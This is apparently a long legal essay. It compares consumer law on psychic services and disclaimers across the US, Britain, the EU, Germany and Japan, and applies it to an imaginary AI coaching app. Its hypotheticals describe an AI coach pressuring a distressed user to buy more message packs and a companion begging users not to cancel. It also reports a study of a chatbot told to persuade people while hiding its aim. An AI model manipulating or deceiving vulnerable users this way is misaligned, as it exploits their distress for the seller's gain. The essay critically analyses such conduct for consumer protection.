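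Suing the spokeswoman also had a drawback, because she apparently received little of the money. Harris later said that she earned 24 cents a minute and other readers 14, according to The Week's *Miss Cleo talks money, fake accents, and 'spooky people'*. If so, the other readers got about 3 cents of every dollar charged. The federal case named the companies and the two men who ran them, who had more control over the advertising and the call targets than she did.

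### Britain's spending limits

British regulators have dealt more directly with the length of a call. A draft of Ofcom's *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* (2024), published in November 2023, set three limits for live entertainment and certain other phone services. When the charge reaches £15, the seller must tell the caller. At £30, the seller must tell the caller again and stop charging unless the caller expressly agrees to continue. At £40, charging must stop, so in practice the seller will end the call.

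If the limits had been the same figures in dollars, a Miss Cleo caller would have reached the three limits after about three, six and eight paid minutes, and the average call would have ended before its twelfth minute. The caller could have dialled again at once, because the limits apply to each call separately. They therefore do little to protect someone who calls every night, although they do interrupt callers who have lost track of time.

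The draft defines live entertainment as content that people would reasonably assume a seller produced "solely or principally" to entertain, delivered in a call between two persons. A psychic line that calls itself entertainment therefore becomes subject to the spending limits, whereas in New York the same label is a possible defence. The words "two persons" are less helpful, because a seller that replaced its psychics with a talking chatbot could argue that only one person was on the line, although Ofcom could reply that the company counts as the second person.

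Ofcom, the communications regulator, made *The Regulation of Premium Rate Services Order 2024* in October 2024. Ofcom's *The future regulation of phone-paid services* explains that it took over direct regulation of these services from the Phone-paid Services Authority on 1 February 2025. The final Order keeps an article on pricing restrictions, along with others on ending subscriptions, reminder notices and vulnerable consumers. In the draft, vulnerability includes emotional distress, and sellers must take reasonable steps to identify and reduce the risks to people in that state. That duty is broader than a price rule and fits many of the callers the Refinery29 writer described.

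### When the minute is no longer for sale

The American Rule is still in force, but it covers a shrinking business. The FTC's *Supporting Statement for Information Collection Provisions of the Trade Regulation Rule* (2025) estimates that about 5,400 sellers offer no more than 16,660 services. The Rule generally does not cover credit card purchases, because other laws let cardholders dispute charges. Miss Cleo's companies took payment by card as well as through 900-number calls, so part of the trade was outside the Rule even then. The British Order can apply to an app purchase charged to a phone bill, but most apps take payment by card or through an app store.

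Apps that sell minutes, messages or gifts could follow Britain's spending limits with few changes. The case against "free" readings also applies easily to apps. If Lantern advertised a free personality reading, asked 30 questions and then charged $9.99 to show the result, the FTC could bring a count much like its first one against Miss Cleo.

The rules have less effect on other business models.

| Hotline rule | Flat monthly subscription | Free app |
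|---|---|---|
| Price in the advertisement | Useful, if it includes the price after any trial | Matters only if the app later sells upgrades |
| Free chance to leave at the start | Works like a free trial that ends without a charge | Adds nothing, because leaving is already free |
| Warnings and limits as spending rises | No effect, because another hour costs the user nothing | No effect |
| Right to withhold a disputed charge | Weaker, because the seller usually has the money already | No effect |

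The British draft requires telephone networks to hold a customer's payment for at least 30 days before passing it to the seller. An app store could do the same with subscription payments, so that money would still be available for refunds if a seller disappeared or its advertisements proved false.

For a company that charges a flat subscription, the renewal rate is the equivalent of a hotline's call average. A Lantern subscriber who leaves after two months pays $19.98, while one who stays a year pays $119.88. Long conversations may even cost the company money, since it pays for the computing, so its most profitable customer could be someone who chats briefly every day and feels unable to cancel. Spending warnings would never reach that person, but easy cancellation and a reminder before each renewal might help.

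A free app that carries advertising earns more the longer people use it, as the psychic hotlines did, but advertisers pay and the user never gets a bill. A regulator would have to count minutes instead of money, as some new chatbot laws do when they require reminders to take a break. A sensible limit is harder to choose in minutes. Anyone who spends forty pounds without meaning to has lost money, but some users may value an hour with a companion chatbot that others would consider wasted.

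## Contract and unfair-trading law in Germany, Britain, the EU and Japan, 2005 to 2026

The hotline rules helped callers who did not know what a call cost, but did little for those who knew the price and were too lonely or frightened to hang up. Lawmakers in Europe and Japan have tried to protect such people by regulating how sellers obtain a customer's agreement. Under these laws, a court can often help a widow who paid for a ritual out of fear without deciding whether the ritual works.

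### The EU's test of credulity

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) applies to nearly every trade, before, during and after a sale. A practice is unfair if it falls short of the care and honesty that customers may expect of a trader, and is likely to lead the average consumer to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". Other articles cover misleading and aggressive practices, and an annex lists 31 practices that are always unfair.

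An authority can order a trader to stop a practice without proving that anyone lost money or that the trader meant any harm. It can also demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the evidence is missing or weak. This weakens the argument, popular with psychics, that nobody can disprove a curse, because a seller who makes it also admits to having no evidence of one. The power to demand evidence covers only factual claims, so an app that tells users they have untapped strength could reply that this is just a compliment.

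Some advertisements that would not fool the average consumer work well on people who believe in astrology. Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a court judges a practice by its effect on the average member of a vulnerable group if the trader could reasonably have foreseen that it was likely to distort only that group's decisions. The group must be clearly identifiable, and its members must be particularly vulnerable because of infirmity, age or "credulity".

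Suppose Lantern, the imaginary app, messages its users: "Saturn is about to test your marriage. Your protection plan costs €12." Most people would delete the message, but users who consult the app every day about their marriage might pay. Lantern could foresee that, especially if it chose the recipients by their past purchases. It could not defend the message by showing that most people ignored it.

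Under the credulity rule, belief itself is not an injury. Someone who believes in astrology and buys an ordinary horoscope at the advertised price has probably made the choice they wanted. The rule protects groups, which is a weakness when software can adapt to individuals. If Lantern's model frightens one user in a way that would work on nobody else, that user is hardly a "clearly identifiable group".

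The ban on undue influence fits that user's situation better. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to apply pressure, even without force, in a way that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. Authorities must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. They must also consider how persistent the trader was, and whether it put disproportionate obstacles in the way of ending the contract.

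Suppose a woman tells her AI companion that her husband has died, and that evening it suggests a more expensive plan. The company has her misfortune in its records, but it is unclear whether the company is "aware" of it, as the ban requires, if only its software has processed the message. The company would have trouble denying awareness if it had set the model to suggest upgrades when users were upset. The ban also requires an effect on a decision about the product, such as buying or keeping it. Renewing a subscription counts, but chatting for an extra hour on a flat-rate plan fits the definition less easily.

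Several of the practices on the annex's blacklist are familiar from the psychic trade.

| Practice that is always unfair | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate claims about the risk to a consumer's or family's personal security if they do not buy | "Your son will have an accident unless you buy this charm." |
| Claiming that a product helps people win games of chance | Lottery numbers from a birth chart |
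| Falsely claiming that a product can cure an illness | "Our coach cures depression." |
| Calling a product free when the consumer has to pay | A free reading that hides its result until the user subscribes |
| Falsely posing as a consumer | A testimonial that the company wrote itself |
| Explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood depends on the sale | A psychic who says she will lose her home if the client stops calling |

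The ban on claims about games of chance does not require proof that the claim is false. The ban on appeals to the trader's livelihood comes close to covering an AI companion that begs a user not to cancel because the company will delete it, but a court would have to treat the character's survival as the trader's livelihood, which would stretch the wording considerably.

The 2005 Directive left contract law to each country, so a regulator could stop a practice while its victims still had to find a national rule that entitled them to a refund. The European Union's (2022) consolidated text includes an article, added later, that requires member states to give harmed consumers remedies such as compensation or an end to the contract.

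### Britain after the Fraudulent Mediums Act

Britain, then an EU member, adopted the Directive through *The Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations 2008*, which repealed the Fraudulent Mediums Act 1951. Baker (2008), in *CPUT nixes slew of consumer laws*, explained that the Directive barred member states from keeping stricter rules of their own in the areas it covered. Britain therefore had to drop various old offences, including mislabelling Madeira. Baker argued that the 1951 Act was unusual among them because it had protected the seller by requiring proof of fraud. After 26 May 2008, mediums had the same duty as other traders not to mislead customers.

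The new Regulations did not require mediums and fortune-tellers to call their work "for entertainment purposes only", although British newspapers and broadcasters reported that year that they would. Davies (2011), in *UK Law & Regulation Regarding Tarot, Divination and Witchcraft*, a solicitor's guide first written in August 2008, found no such requirement in the Regulations, which never mention tarot readers or mediums. Davies also quotes the government department's emailed reply to a worried tarot reader. Officials wrote that, provided the marketing was not misleading, "we do not believe tarot readers will need to give disclaimers". They thought a sale was unlikely to be unfair if the customer knew "full well" what they were buying. The email does not bind a court, but it is consistent with the text of the Regulations.

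British television advertisements for live, personal psychic readings by premium-rate phone must carry a disclaimer. The television advertising code banned these advertisements until September 2010. Ofcom (2011), in guidance to broadcasters, explained that specially licensed channels could now carry them if both the advertisement and the service stated that they were for entertainment only. On-screen text was not enough by itself, because the whole presentation had to fit the label. Presenters could not claim accuracy, predict specific events such as marriages or new jobs, encourage excessive use, or give "life-changing advice", which included direct advice that a viewer could reasonably act on. Clearcast, the body that clears television advertisements, includes the rules in its later guidance, *NOG 15. Faith, religion and equivalent systems of belief*.

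The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has since replaced and updated the 2008 Regulations, according to the UK government's *Technical note*. The change took effect on 6 April 2025, when the Competition and Markets Authority also replaced its old guidance, *Consumer Protection from Unfair Trading Regulations* (2025). The new Act keeps credulity as a source of vulnerability and adds a person's circumstances, which could include bereavement or divorce. A medium or an AI companion company that exploits a grieving customer now risks being fined directly by the regulator.

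Most of the published decisions on psychics come from the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). In January 2012 it upheld a complaint against Psychics-Live, a website that promised accurate readings from "genuine clairvoyant psychics", even though the home page carried an entertainment disclaimer in its header and footer. The company argued that science could neither prove nor disprove psychic ability. But it had no documentary evidence, which the advertising code requires for claims that consumers are likely to regard as objective.

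Psychics-Live had also claimed to have existed since 1998, and cited an archived copy of its web page from that December as evidence. The page belonged to a pornography site. The ASA only told the company not to run the advertisement again in that form, and customers got no money back.

The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP), which writes the code, has issued guidance based on such rulings. CAP's *Psychics, spiritualists, fortune tellers, astrologers and clairvoyants* tells advertisers not to promise to break curses or exploit credulous people, and generally to replace "help" with "advice", which describes what the psychic does without implying a result. Sellers of lucky charms may present them as jewellery or as a prompt to think positively. According to CAP's *Spiritual and Psychic Services*, psychic advertisers have been unable to document that their services work.

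When coaches and therapists can produce a study, the ASA examines what the study measured. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *ASA monthly insights October 2025* (2025) describes a ruling on "belief coding", a therapy advertised for anxiety, nicotine addiction and other problems. The advertiser's study recorded brain activity during a session but did not mention medical conditions.

### The German card-reader's bill

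In *Vereinbarung über Lebensberatung in Verbindung mit Kartenlegen* (2011), decided on 13 January, Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, took the position that magic does not work but held that a client might still have to pay for it. A self-employed woman offered "life coaching", mainly by reading cards. In September 2007 a man in a crisis over his relationship found her online. She read the cards for him by telephone many times, on private and professional questions, and in 2008 he paid her more than €35,000. She later sued him for another €6,723.50 for January 2009. Two lower courts in Stuttgart rejected her claim.

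Under German law, nobody can demand a service that is impossible for anyone to perform. The Bundesgerichtshof held that magical help is such a service, because nobody can provide it under the laws of nature or the present state of science. It said that magical powers belong to belief, superstition or delusion, and that a judge cannot recognise them as a cause of real events. An American court would have more trouble ruling this way if the seller's claims were religious, because *Ballard* bars a jury from deciding whether religious doctrines are true.

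A coach who only gives advice promises something possible, and so does a fairground fortune-teller whose customers expect only amusement. Courts have to work out what the seller promised from the whole agreement, including the price. In one case, card-reading made up at least 85% of the seller's work. She had told her client that she had heard her predictions came true, promised to use her "energy" to help him find a partner, and offered a ritual with candles. The judges accepted that he had paid for magic and not just for a conversation, and thought the high price supported that view.

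Normally, a seller who cannot perform a service loses the right to payment, and the Stuttgart appeal court had applied only that rule. The Bundesgerichtshof pointed out that the parties can agree otherwise. A client may knowingly pay for a service whose effect nobody can demonstrate, and so accept the risk that it does nothing. Letting the client refuse to pay because the seller could not prove that magic exists would contradict that agreement. The man had used and paid for the readings over a long period, so the judges thought he might well have made such an agreement.

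The judges sent the case back to the appeal court without awarding the woman her fee. The appeal court had to establish what the parties had agreed and, if necessary, whether the contract was void under section 138 of the German Civil Code, which covers agreements that offend good morals. The judges said courts must not demand too much before declaring such a contract void, because many people who buy these services are in a difficult period of life, or are gullible, inexperienced or mentally unstable.

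Section 138 therefore limits the freedom to buy magic. The seller's best argument for payment is that the client knowingly took a chance on something unprovable, but a person in a severe crisis may not be able to weigh the risk. The €35,000 could be evidence either that the man wanted magic badly enough to accept the risk or that the woman exploited him.

### Japan's right to cancel

Japan's *Consumer Contract Act* (2000), in Japanese Law Translation's English version with later amendments, lets a consumer cancel a contract if four things happened while the seller was soliciting the sale. The difficulty of verifying the seller's powers is part of this legal test.

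1. The seller invoked supernatural senses or other special abilities that are difficult to verify rationally.
2. The seller used them to stir up fear that the consumer or a relative could not escape some serious harm, or took advantage of a fear the consumer already had.
3. The seller told the consumer that the contract was indispensable for avoiding the harm.
4. This pressure overwhelmed the consumer, who agreed to the contract as a result.

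The consumer does not have to show that the warning was false or that the seller disbelieved it, so a Japanese judge can avoid the two questions that divided the US Supreme Court in *Ballard*.

A consumer leaflet from Chiba Prefecture gives a typical example. A self-described faith healer draws out someone's family worries, warns that things will get worse without an immediate exorcism, and sells them an ornament that will supposedly perform it. A court would not need to decide whether the ornament can drive out spirits, and the leaflet does not address the question.

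Japan added this right in 2018. The House of Representatives wrote some of that year's new grounds into the bill, according to a summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice (2018). Legislators widened the right in December 2022, after a man who blamed the Unification Church for his family's ruin killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe. A later guide from the ministry confirms that religious corporations count as traders under the Act. The wider right took effect on 5 January 2023.

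| | Before the 2022 amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces the harm | The consumer | The consumer or a relative |
| When the harm occurs | In the future | Now or in the future |
| Source of the fear | The seller stirs it up | The seller stirs it up or exploits an existing fear |
| Time to cancel after escaping the pressure | 1 year | 3 years |
| Time to cancel after the contract | 5 years | 10 years |

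A government panel recommended longer time limits for cancelling contracts because people need time to escape mind control (Jiji Press, 2022). The longer limits also cover older contracts if the right to cancel them had not yet lapsed (Cabinet Office of Japan, 2022). The right applies only to contracts made from 15 June 2019, so the oldest claims will expire in 2029.

Sapporo City's guide warns that a consumer who wants to cancel must prove the facts. That is difficult after a conversation in somebody's living room, though an app user may still have every message. Under the Act, a consumer who did not know they could cancel has to give back only whatever benefit they still have from the purchase, which is probably very little for a frightening reading.

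Fortune-telling websites show how the clause might apply to an app. Fujimino City, near Tokyo, describes a person who saw an advertisement for people anxious about the future and tried a free reading. A fortune-teller then asked by message whether they wanted to stay unhappy. Soon each exchange of messages cost points, and the customer spent about ¥500,000. When they tried to leave, the site replied that a guardian spirit would soon give them a large sum and that stopping now would waste everything.

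That reply may fall outside the special-ability clause, because it promises a gain and does not threaten harm. Consumers may still be able to cancel under another part of the Act, which applies when a seller presents an uncertain future payment as certain and they believe it. Yamagata Prefecture warned of a similar site in October 2023, after a woman in her fifties paid about ¥3 million in the hope of winning the lottery. According to the prefecture, such sites send the same seemingly personal messages to many users, and customers struggle to recover their money.

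Complaint figures do not clearly show that the right deterred sellers. Consumer centres recorded 1,559 complaints about luck-improving sales in the 2018 financial year, according to Chiba Prefecture (2022). The number fell to 1,177 in 2020 and rose to 1,435 in 2021. The rise does not prove that the law failed, because people may complain more once they know they have a remedy.

Published judgments under the special-ability clause are hard to find. A more useful precedent for heavy spending is a June 2020 ruling in which the Tokyo District Court let a retired bank employee cancel purchases of jewellery and furs. The court applied a different rule, which covers sales that the seller knows greatly exceed the normal quantity for that consumer. Izumi (2023), in an article on the case, reports that the disputed dealings lasted from May 2014 to February 2018. In October 2016 the woman scored 29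 out of 30 on a cognitive test in which 23 or less suggests dementia, so the quantity rule could protect her even though a screening test would not have flagged her.

### One heavy user under both laws

Suppose Mia, who is 24, starts using Lantern's AI coach after her marriage ends. She talks to it for three hours a night and spends €4,800 in a year on packs of extra messages. She writes that she wants to stop, but buys another pack after the coach answers that she is close to a breakthrough and will repeat the mistakes that ended her marriage if she stops now.

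In Germany, the rule on impossible services would not help Mia, because Lantern promised advice from software, and software can give advice, whether good or bad. She would have to rely on section 138. Her crisis helps her case, and so would evidence that similar coaches offer unlimited chat for about €120 a year, because German courts usually look for both exploitation and a marked imbalance between price and value. Lantern would reply that she bought each pack separately at a clear and ordinary price. A court would also judge each contract as of the day she made it, so any packs she bought before the crisis would be much harder to challenge.

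Under Japan's special-ability clause, Mia would have to show that the coach claimed an insight that is difficult to verify. Lantern might fall outside the clause if it said that its predictions come from ordinary data analysis, which researchers can test. But that would also make the prediction a checkable claim, and Japanese consumers can cancel if a seller misstates an important fact about a product. Even if the clause applied, Lantern could argue that a repeated mistake in love is too vague to be a serious harm, and that the coach never called another pack indispensable.

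Other parts of the Japanese Act fit Mia's case better. One applies when a consumer with little experience of life is worried about something such as marriage, and a seller exploits that worry by claiming without reasonable grounds that a product is necessary. Mia might qualify at 24, but a 50-year-old in the same distress probably would not. The Act's quantity rule does not require inexperience. Lantern's records would show how far Mia's purchases exceeded those of other users, although the company could argue that heavy use is normal for someone going through a divorce.

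Japan's Consumer Contract Act also has a clause for "date sales", in which a seller exploits a young buyer's romantic feelings and threatens to end the relationship unless they buy something. If a companion chatbot made the same threat to a user who had fallen in love with it, the tactic would match almost exactly. But the clause assumes that the buyer has feelings for the person making the sale, and a court would have to decide whether a character in an app counts as that person.

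Small changes to Mia's case would alter the result.

| Change | Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| She pays a flat €120 a year for the same hours. | Section 138 is unlikely to help, because the price is ordinary. | The quantity rule is unlikely to help, because she bought unlimited use once. |
| The coach says the stars foretell an illness that only a €500 ritual can prevent. | The service is impossible, and her crisis strengthens the case for voiding the contract. | She has a strong case for cancelling. |
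| She is calm and curious, and pays €500 for a reading she knows nobody can verify. | She probably owes the fee. | The special-ability clause does not apply, because the seller used no fear. |
| The coach is free, and she neglects her friends and sleep. | Voiding the contract would return no money. | Cancelling would return no money. |

An expert paper published by Japan's Cabinet Office (2016) distinguished sellers who knowingly exploit a consumer's poor judgement from sellers who create or worsen it. An app that made Mia more dependent each week would belong in the second group. The Japanese clauses mostly describe particular sales tactics, such as making a threat or raising a false hope, and a product may gradually make someone more reliant on it without using any of them. The preface to a textbook marking 25 years of the Act, from the legal publisher Yuhikaku, reports a view that reform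 has stalled, partly because AI and social media make it easy to exploit people's cognitive biases.

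## Whether an entertainment disclaimer protects the seller, 1983 to 2026

The German card-reader could claim her fee only if her client had knowingly paid for magic that might do nothing. Many sellers try to use an entertainment disclaimer to show that their customers knew the same about what they were buying. They reason that a customer who accepts the disclaimer cannot later complain that the reading was false. Where a statute exempts entertainment, as New York's does, the disclaimer is some evidence that the exemption applies. Elsewhere, its value depends on what the seller is accused of.

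### Headlines and fine print

The American approach to fine print comes largely from the *Policy Statement on Deception*, a letter that the FTC (1983) sent to a congressional committee over the dissent of two commissioners. In it, the agency explained that it judges an advertisement by its net impression, looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately", a phrase it borrowed from a court.

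The maker of Listerine mouthwash conceded in its advertising that Listerine would not absolutely prevent colds, then promised fewer colds. The FTC held in 1975 that the concession did not correct the false message that Listerine prevents colds. Lantern, the imaginary app, would have the same problem if its sales page promised that "the cards know what is coming" above a footer reading "for entertainment only". Someone who noticed both lines could easily take the footer for a formality.

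The FTC reasoned that accurate text may not correct a false headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline. If a seller first reaches a customer through a deceptive advertisement, it may have broken the law even if the customer learns the truth before paying. A company whose only disclaimer is in its terms of service could therefore still be liable for a deceptive advertisement.

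A signed disclaimer does not necessarily protect the seller either. Customers of the car dealer Peacock Buick signed contracts stating that they did not need credit life insurance to get a loan, but salespeople persuaded some of them to ignore the warning. An app's chatbot can do the same. Lantern's terms could describe its readings as a game while its adviser tells a worried user that the chart is clear and the time to act is now.

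Fine print can sometimes narrow a claim, but apparently not retract it. The headline of one contest advertisement was possibly misleading, but the FTC accepted that the text below corrected it, because nobody could enter the contest without reading that text. In another case, the FTC let the manufacturer Litton use small type to add "Litton and one other brand" to a claim about a survey of independent technicians, but not to reveal that the survey covered only agencies Litton had authorised.

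The FTC's policy on opinions helps sellers of readings most. The agency generally does not bring cases over subjective claims, such as how something tastes, or over opinions whose source and limits consumers understand. A clear disclaimer could help consumers understand the limits. The protection ends if the seller does not honestly hold the opinion or misrepresents the qualifications behind it. If Lantern sold a model's text as the view of an astrologer with 20 years' practice, no astrologer would hold that view, and an entertainment disclaimer would not correct buyers' mistaken belief about who wrote it. Lantern could not defend itself by proving that its model writes better horoscopes than people do, because the FTC takes consumers' preferences as given and would not require buyers to justify wanting a human astrologer.

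When a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. One of its examples is a cure marketed to the terminally ill. A widow offered messages from her late husband may disregard a disclaimer that a party guest would accept. A practice can also be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers, so a company cannot win just by showing that most users treat the readings as a game.

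The FTC promised restraint over cheap products that people buy often and can easily evaluate, because a seller who depends on repeat customers has little reason to lie about them. A $2.99 reading is cheap and people may buy it often, but they can't evaluate it, so repeat purchases are weak evidence that the seller is honest.

The agency has since become more sceptical of standard disclaimers. Under its guides on testimonials, it used to let advertisers feature an unusually successful customer alongside a notice such as "Results not typical". It dropped that rule in 2009, after testing advertisements with either a prominent version of the notice or a blunter warning that readers were not likely to have similar results. Neither notice did enough to stop people taking the results as representative. In the revised guides, the agency told advertisers to disclose what customers can generally expect.

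In a 2016 policy statement on homeopathic remedies, the FTC accepted that a seller might avoid deception by making buyers understand that no scientific evidence supports the product and that its claims rest on theories from the 1700s that most modern medical experts reject. It doubted that many sellers would succeed, because a label that promises relief while denying any evidence of relief contradicts itself. To follow this advice, an astrology app that predicts a turning point in a user's life would have to state beside the prediction that nobody has shown that the planets affect people's lives.

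### The Maria Duval letters

The argument that customers were only buying entertainment was considered in full in the criminal case of Patrice Runner, a Canadian and French citizen who ran a mail-order psychic business from 1994 to 2014. The business took more than $175 million from over 1.3 million people in the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian Man Sentenced for Operating $175M Psychic Mass-Mailing Fraud Scheme*. Judge Guido Calabresi (2025), in *United States v. Runner*, gives a lower figure of more than $150 million.

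Runner's company in Montreal rented lists of people who had bought from other mail-order businesses, and he tended to choose people over 55 with low incomes. Each got a letter in the name of Maria Duval, who had supposedly foreseen a windfall for them in a vision. Duval was a real person with a reputation as a psychic in France. She had licensed her name and likeness to the company but played no part in the letters. Copywriters wrote some, and Runner wrote many himself.

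Recipients filled in a questionnaire and could enclose up to $20. The company entered their answers into a computer and sent back a reading of 16 to 18 pages, some of it the same for everyone and some based on the answers. A simple personality app works in roughly the same way and could lawfully sell the same document under an honest description, but Runner's customers believed that Duval had read their letters.

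Anyone who kept replying kept receiving offers, about 60 in all, most of them for around $45.

| Offer | What the letter promised | What the customer got |
|---|---|---|
| "Ring of Re" | A ring finished in thick gold, with a one-carat sapphire that Duval had brought back from Madagascar | A ring that the company bought in bulk for $2.81 |
| "Vibratory Crystal" | A crystal at least five million years old from a remote village in Paraguay | A crystal from the same bulk supplier, made in or shipped from China |
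| Seven "vibratory ceremonies" | Rituals for seven wishes that the customer wrote on parchment | A trinket, but nobody performed any ceremonies |
| List of lucky days | A personal list from Duval | A generic list with the customer's name on it |

In June 2023 a federal jury convicted Runner on 14 of 18 counts, including mail and wire fraud, and he received a ten-year sentence. On appeal he argued that magic is obviously unreal, so a lack of magic could not have harmed anyone, and that his customers had wanted and received hope, mystery and entertainment. Many had bought repeatedly, and an expert had told the jury that the value of some products is subjective. Courthouse News' *Second Circuit keeps supernatural Canadian con man behind bars* (2025) reported that his lawyer also said customers had a First Amendment right to believe in magic and deal with a company that sells it.

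### Why the entertainment defence failed

This argument had some support in the precedents of the court hearing the case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, which covers New York. For decades that court had required prosecutors to prove that a defendant intended to harm victims as well as deceive them, and that the harm affected "the very nature of the bargain". A lie that only persuaded people to buy something they would otherwise have refused was not enough. If Runner's customers had paid for an evening of hope and got one, a lie about who signed the letter might not have counted as fraud.

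The Supreme Court undermined this defence in *Kousisis v. United States*, decided after the Second Circuit had heard Runner's appeal. A contractor had won work on two painting projects in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed along cheques and invoices while the supplies came from elsewhere. The contractor argued that prosecutors had to prove he meant to cause an economic loss. The Court instead endorsed the theory of fraudulent inducement, under which a material lie told to get money is enough, even if the victim loses no money overall. A lie is material if it could lead a reasonable person to act differently.

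On 9 July 2025 the Second Circuit upheld Runner's convictions. Calabresi wrote that the letters lied about who had sent them and what customers would get for their money, and that such lies are just as fraudulent in letters "with fantastical content". The jury could reject the claim that customers had received what they bargained for without deciding whether magic exists. The judges declined to define the word "psychic" and left open whether an offer of supernatural help can be a fraud in itself.

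The lies that decided the case were checkable claims. An invoice showed where the rings came from, and the company had no psychic on staff who could have performed a ceremony. Runner's lawyers tried to present these claims as details of a larger claim about magic, but prosecutors had told the jury that the objects were cheap trinkets, not what the letters described.

Suppose Lantern invents an astrologer called Elena, puts her signature on every reading and charges $40 for her personal attention. After *Runner*, customers' enjoyment of the readings would be no defence. If the company instead advertises "readings written by software, for fun" and delivers them, prosecutors could make little use of *Runner*, even if the readings are foolish.

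Materiality may be the main dispute in cases between these extremes. The Supreme Court called it a demanding requirement, because it separates fraud from everyday misstatements. Two justices complained that the majority had endorsed inducement theory more broadly than it needed to. Runner didn't argue that his lies were immaterial until he sent a late letter to the appeals court, which refused to consider the point. An app company could argue more carefully that its users come for the text and don't care who wrote it. That would be hard to maintain if the company had paid to advertise human astrologers, or had found in tests that more people subscribed when it advertised them.

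Runner also wanted the court to exclude satisfied customers from the loss used to calculate his sentence. The judges did not decide this, because the trial judge had based the ten-year term on other factors. Customer satisfaction may therefore still affect a punishment, even where it does not excuse the crime.

### Disclaimers that victims signed

The opinion in *Runner* mentions no printed disclaimer, but an earlier case suggests that one would not have protected the defendant. In *United States v. Weaver* (2017), the same court considered Vendstar, which sold sweet-dispensing machines to about 7,000 people. The Second Circuit Criminal Law Blog's *Court Dispenses With Fraud Defense Based on Gumball Victims' Disclaimers* explains that the most popular package cost $10,000 for 30 machines and a first supply of sweets. Salespeople promised unrealistic earnings and invented stories about their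 own success with the machines.

Every buyer signed a contract stating, in capital letters, that Vendstar had guaranteed no earnings and that no spoken promise had influenced the buyer. When buyers asked about these clauses, salespeople called them "legalese" or "mumbo-jumbo". The chief executive, Edward Weaver, argued that the clauses made his staff's promises immaterial.

The judges replied that materiality depends on whether a lie tends to influence people, while a disclaimer of reliance concerns whether it influenced this buyer. Federal fraud law does not require proof that victims relied on the lie, or that relying on it was reasonable. A jury could weigh the clauses as evidence, but they did not defeat the charge. In 1957, the Brooklyn magistrate in *Rosenberg* had taken a similar view of a slip signed by a tearoom customer.

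The court accepted that such clauses may sometimes defeat a civil claim for damages, because a buyer who sues for fraud usually has to show reasonable reliance. A disclaimer can therefore stop a cheated customer from recovering money while doing little to protect the seller from prosecution. This is bad for buyers of readings, since prosecutors will seldom take up a loss of $45.

### A case in which warnings helped

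Warnings helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided by a Georgia court in May 2025. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had embezzled the group's money, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. Judge Tracie Cason ruled against him without a trial. According to the ABA Journal, Riehl had already seen disclaimers warning that ChatGPT's information might be wrong.

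The judge reasoned that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of "actual facts" without checking it. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, stresses that Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, knew the lawsuit was more recent than the model's information, and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. The judge also found that Walters had not proved negligence or actual malice, the higher standard of fault that applies to public figures, and Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. Each ground was enough to defeat the claim, so the case is limited authority on what a disclaimer can do by itself.

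Defamation law protects the reputation of the person a false statement describes, and Walters's reputation did not suffer because Riehl, the only reader, did not believe what he read. Consumer law instead protects the reader who pays. The FTC does not have to show that a seller fooled any particular person, and a sceptical journalist is not typical of people who open a tarot app after a break-up.

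The warnings also suited the product, because they told users to check ChatGPT's answers and Riehl could check his against the actual lawsuit. Such a warning is much less useful for a credence good, such as an app's prediction of a difficult month, because the user has nothing to look up.

One part of the ruling could help sellers of AI readings whether or not they print a notice. The think tank AEI reports that Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this particular answer would probably be false. Knowing that a model sometimes errs was not enough. If other courts extend that reasoning to fraud, it will be hard to hold a company responsible for a single false prediction that no employee saw. The company's sales page is different because employees wrote and approved it.

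Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that disclaimers will remain effective, because people will be more likely to take AI's answers as fact as they come to trust it and use it for everyday decisions. A judge who asks what a reasonable user believes would then have to consider how people actually respond to disclaimers.

### Whether notices change belief

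Experiments suggest that a notice does little when people already know what it tells them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some saw a label attributing it to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human expert, and the rest saw no label. Support for the policy rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone believed them.

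Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested notices in live conversation, which is closer to using an AI coach. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults discussed a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them and hide that aim. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent card and banner, modeled on a new European label, identifying the text as AI-generated. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose.

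Without a notice, attitudes moved by 12.6 points out of 100. With the AI label they moved by 13.1, which was statistically equivalent. When people also saw the instructions, the shift fell to 6.3. The label added little, since at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI, but the instructions gave them new information. Erlei's customers had also changed their choices when they could see what an expert's model was set to maximise.

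"For entertainment only" shares something with both kinds of notice. Like the chatbot's instructions, it is about purpose, but it states the purpose of the text and omits the seller's. A more informative notice on a coaching app might read "we tuned this coach to increase renewals". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note that such a disclosure depends on what the company reports, and recommend making it binding and open to audit. They also expect that its effect could fade as people get used to it.

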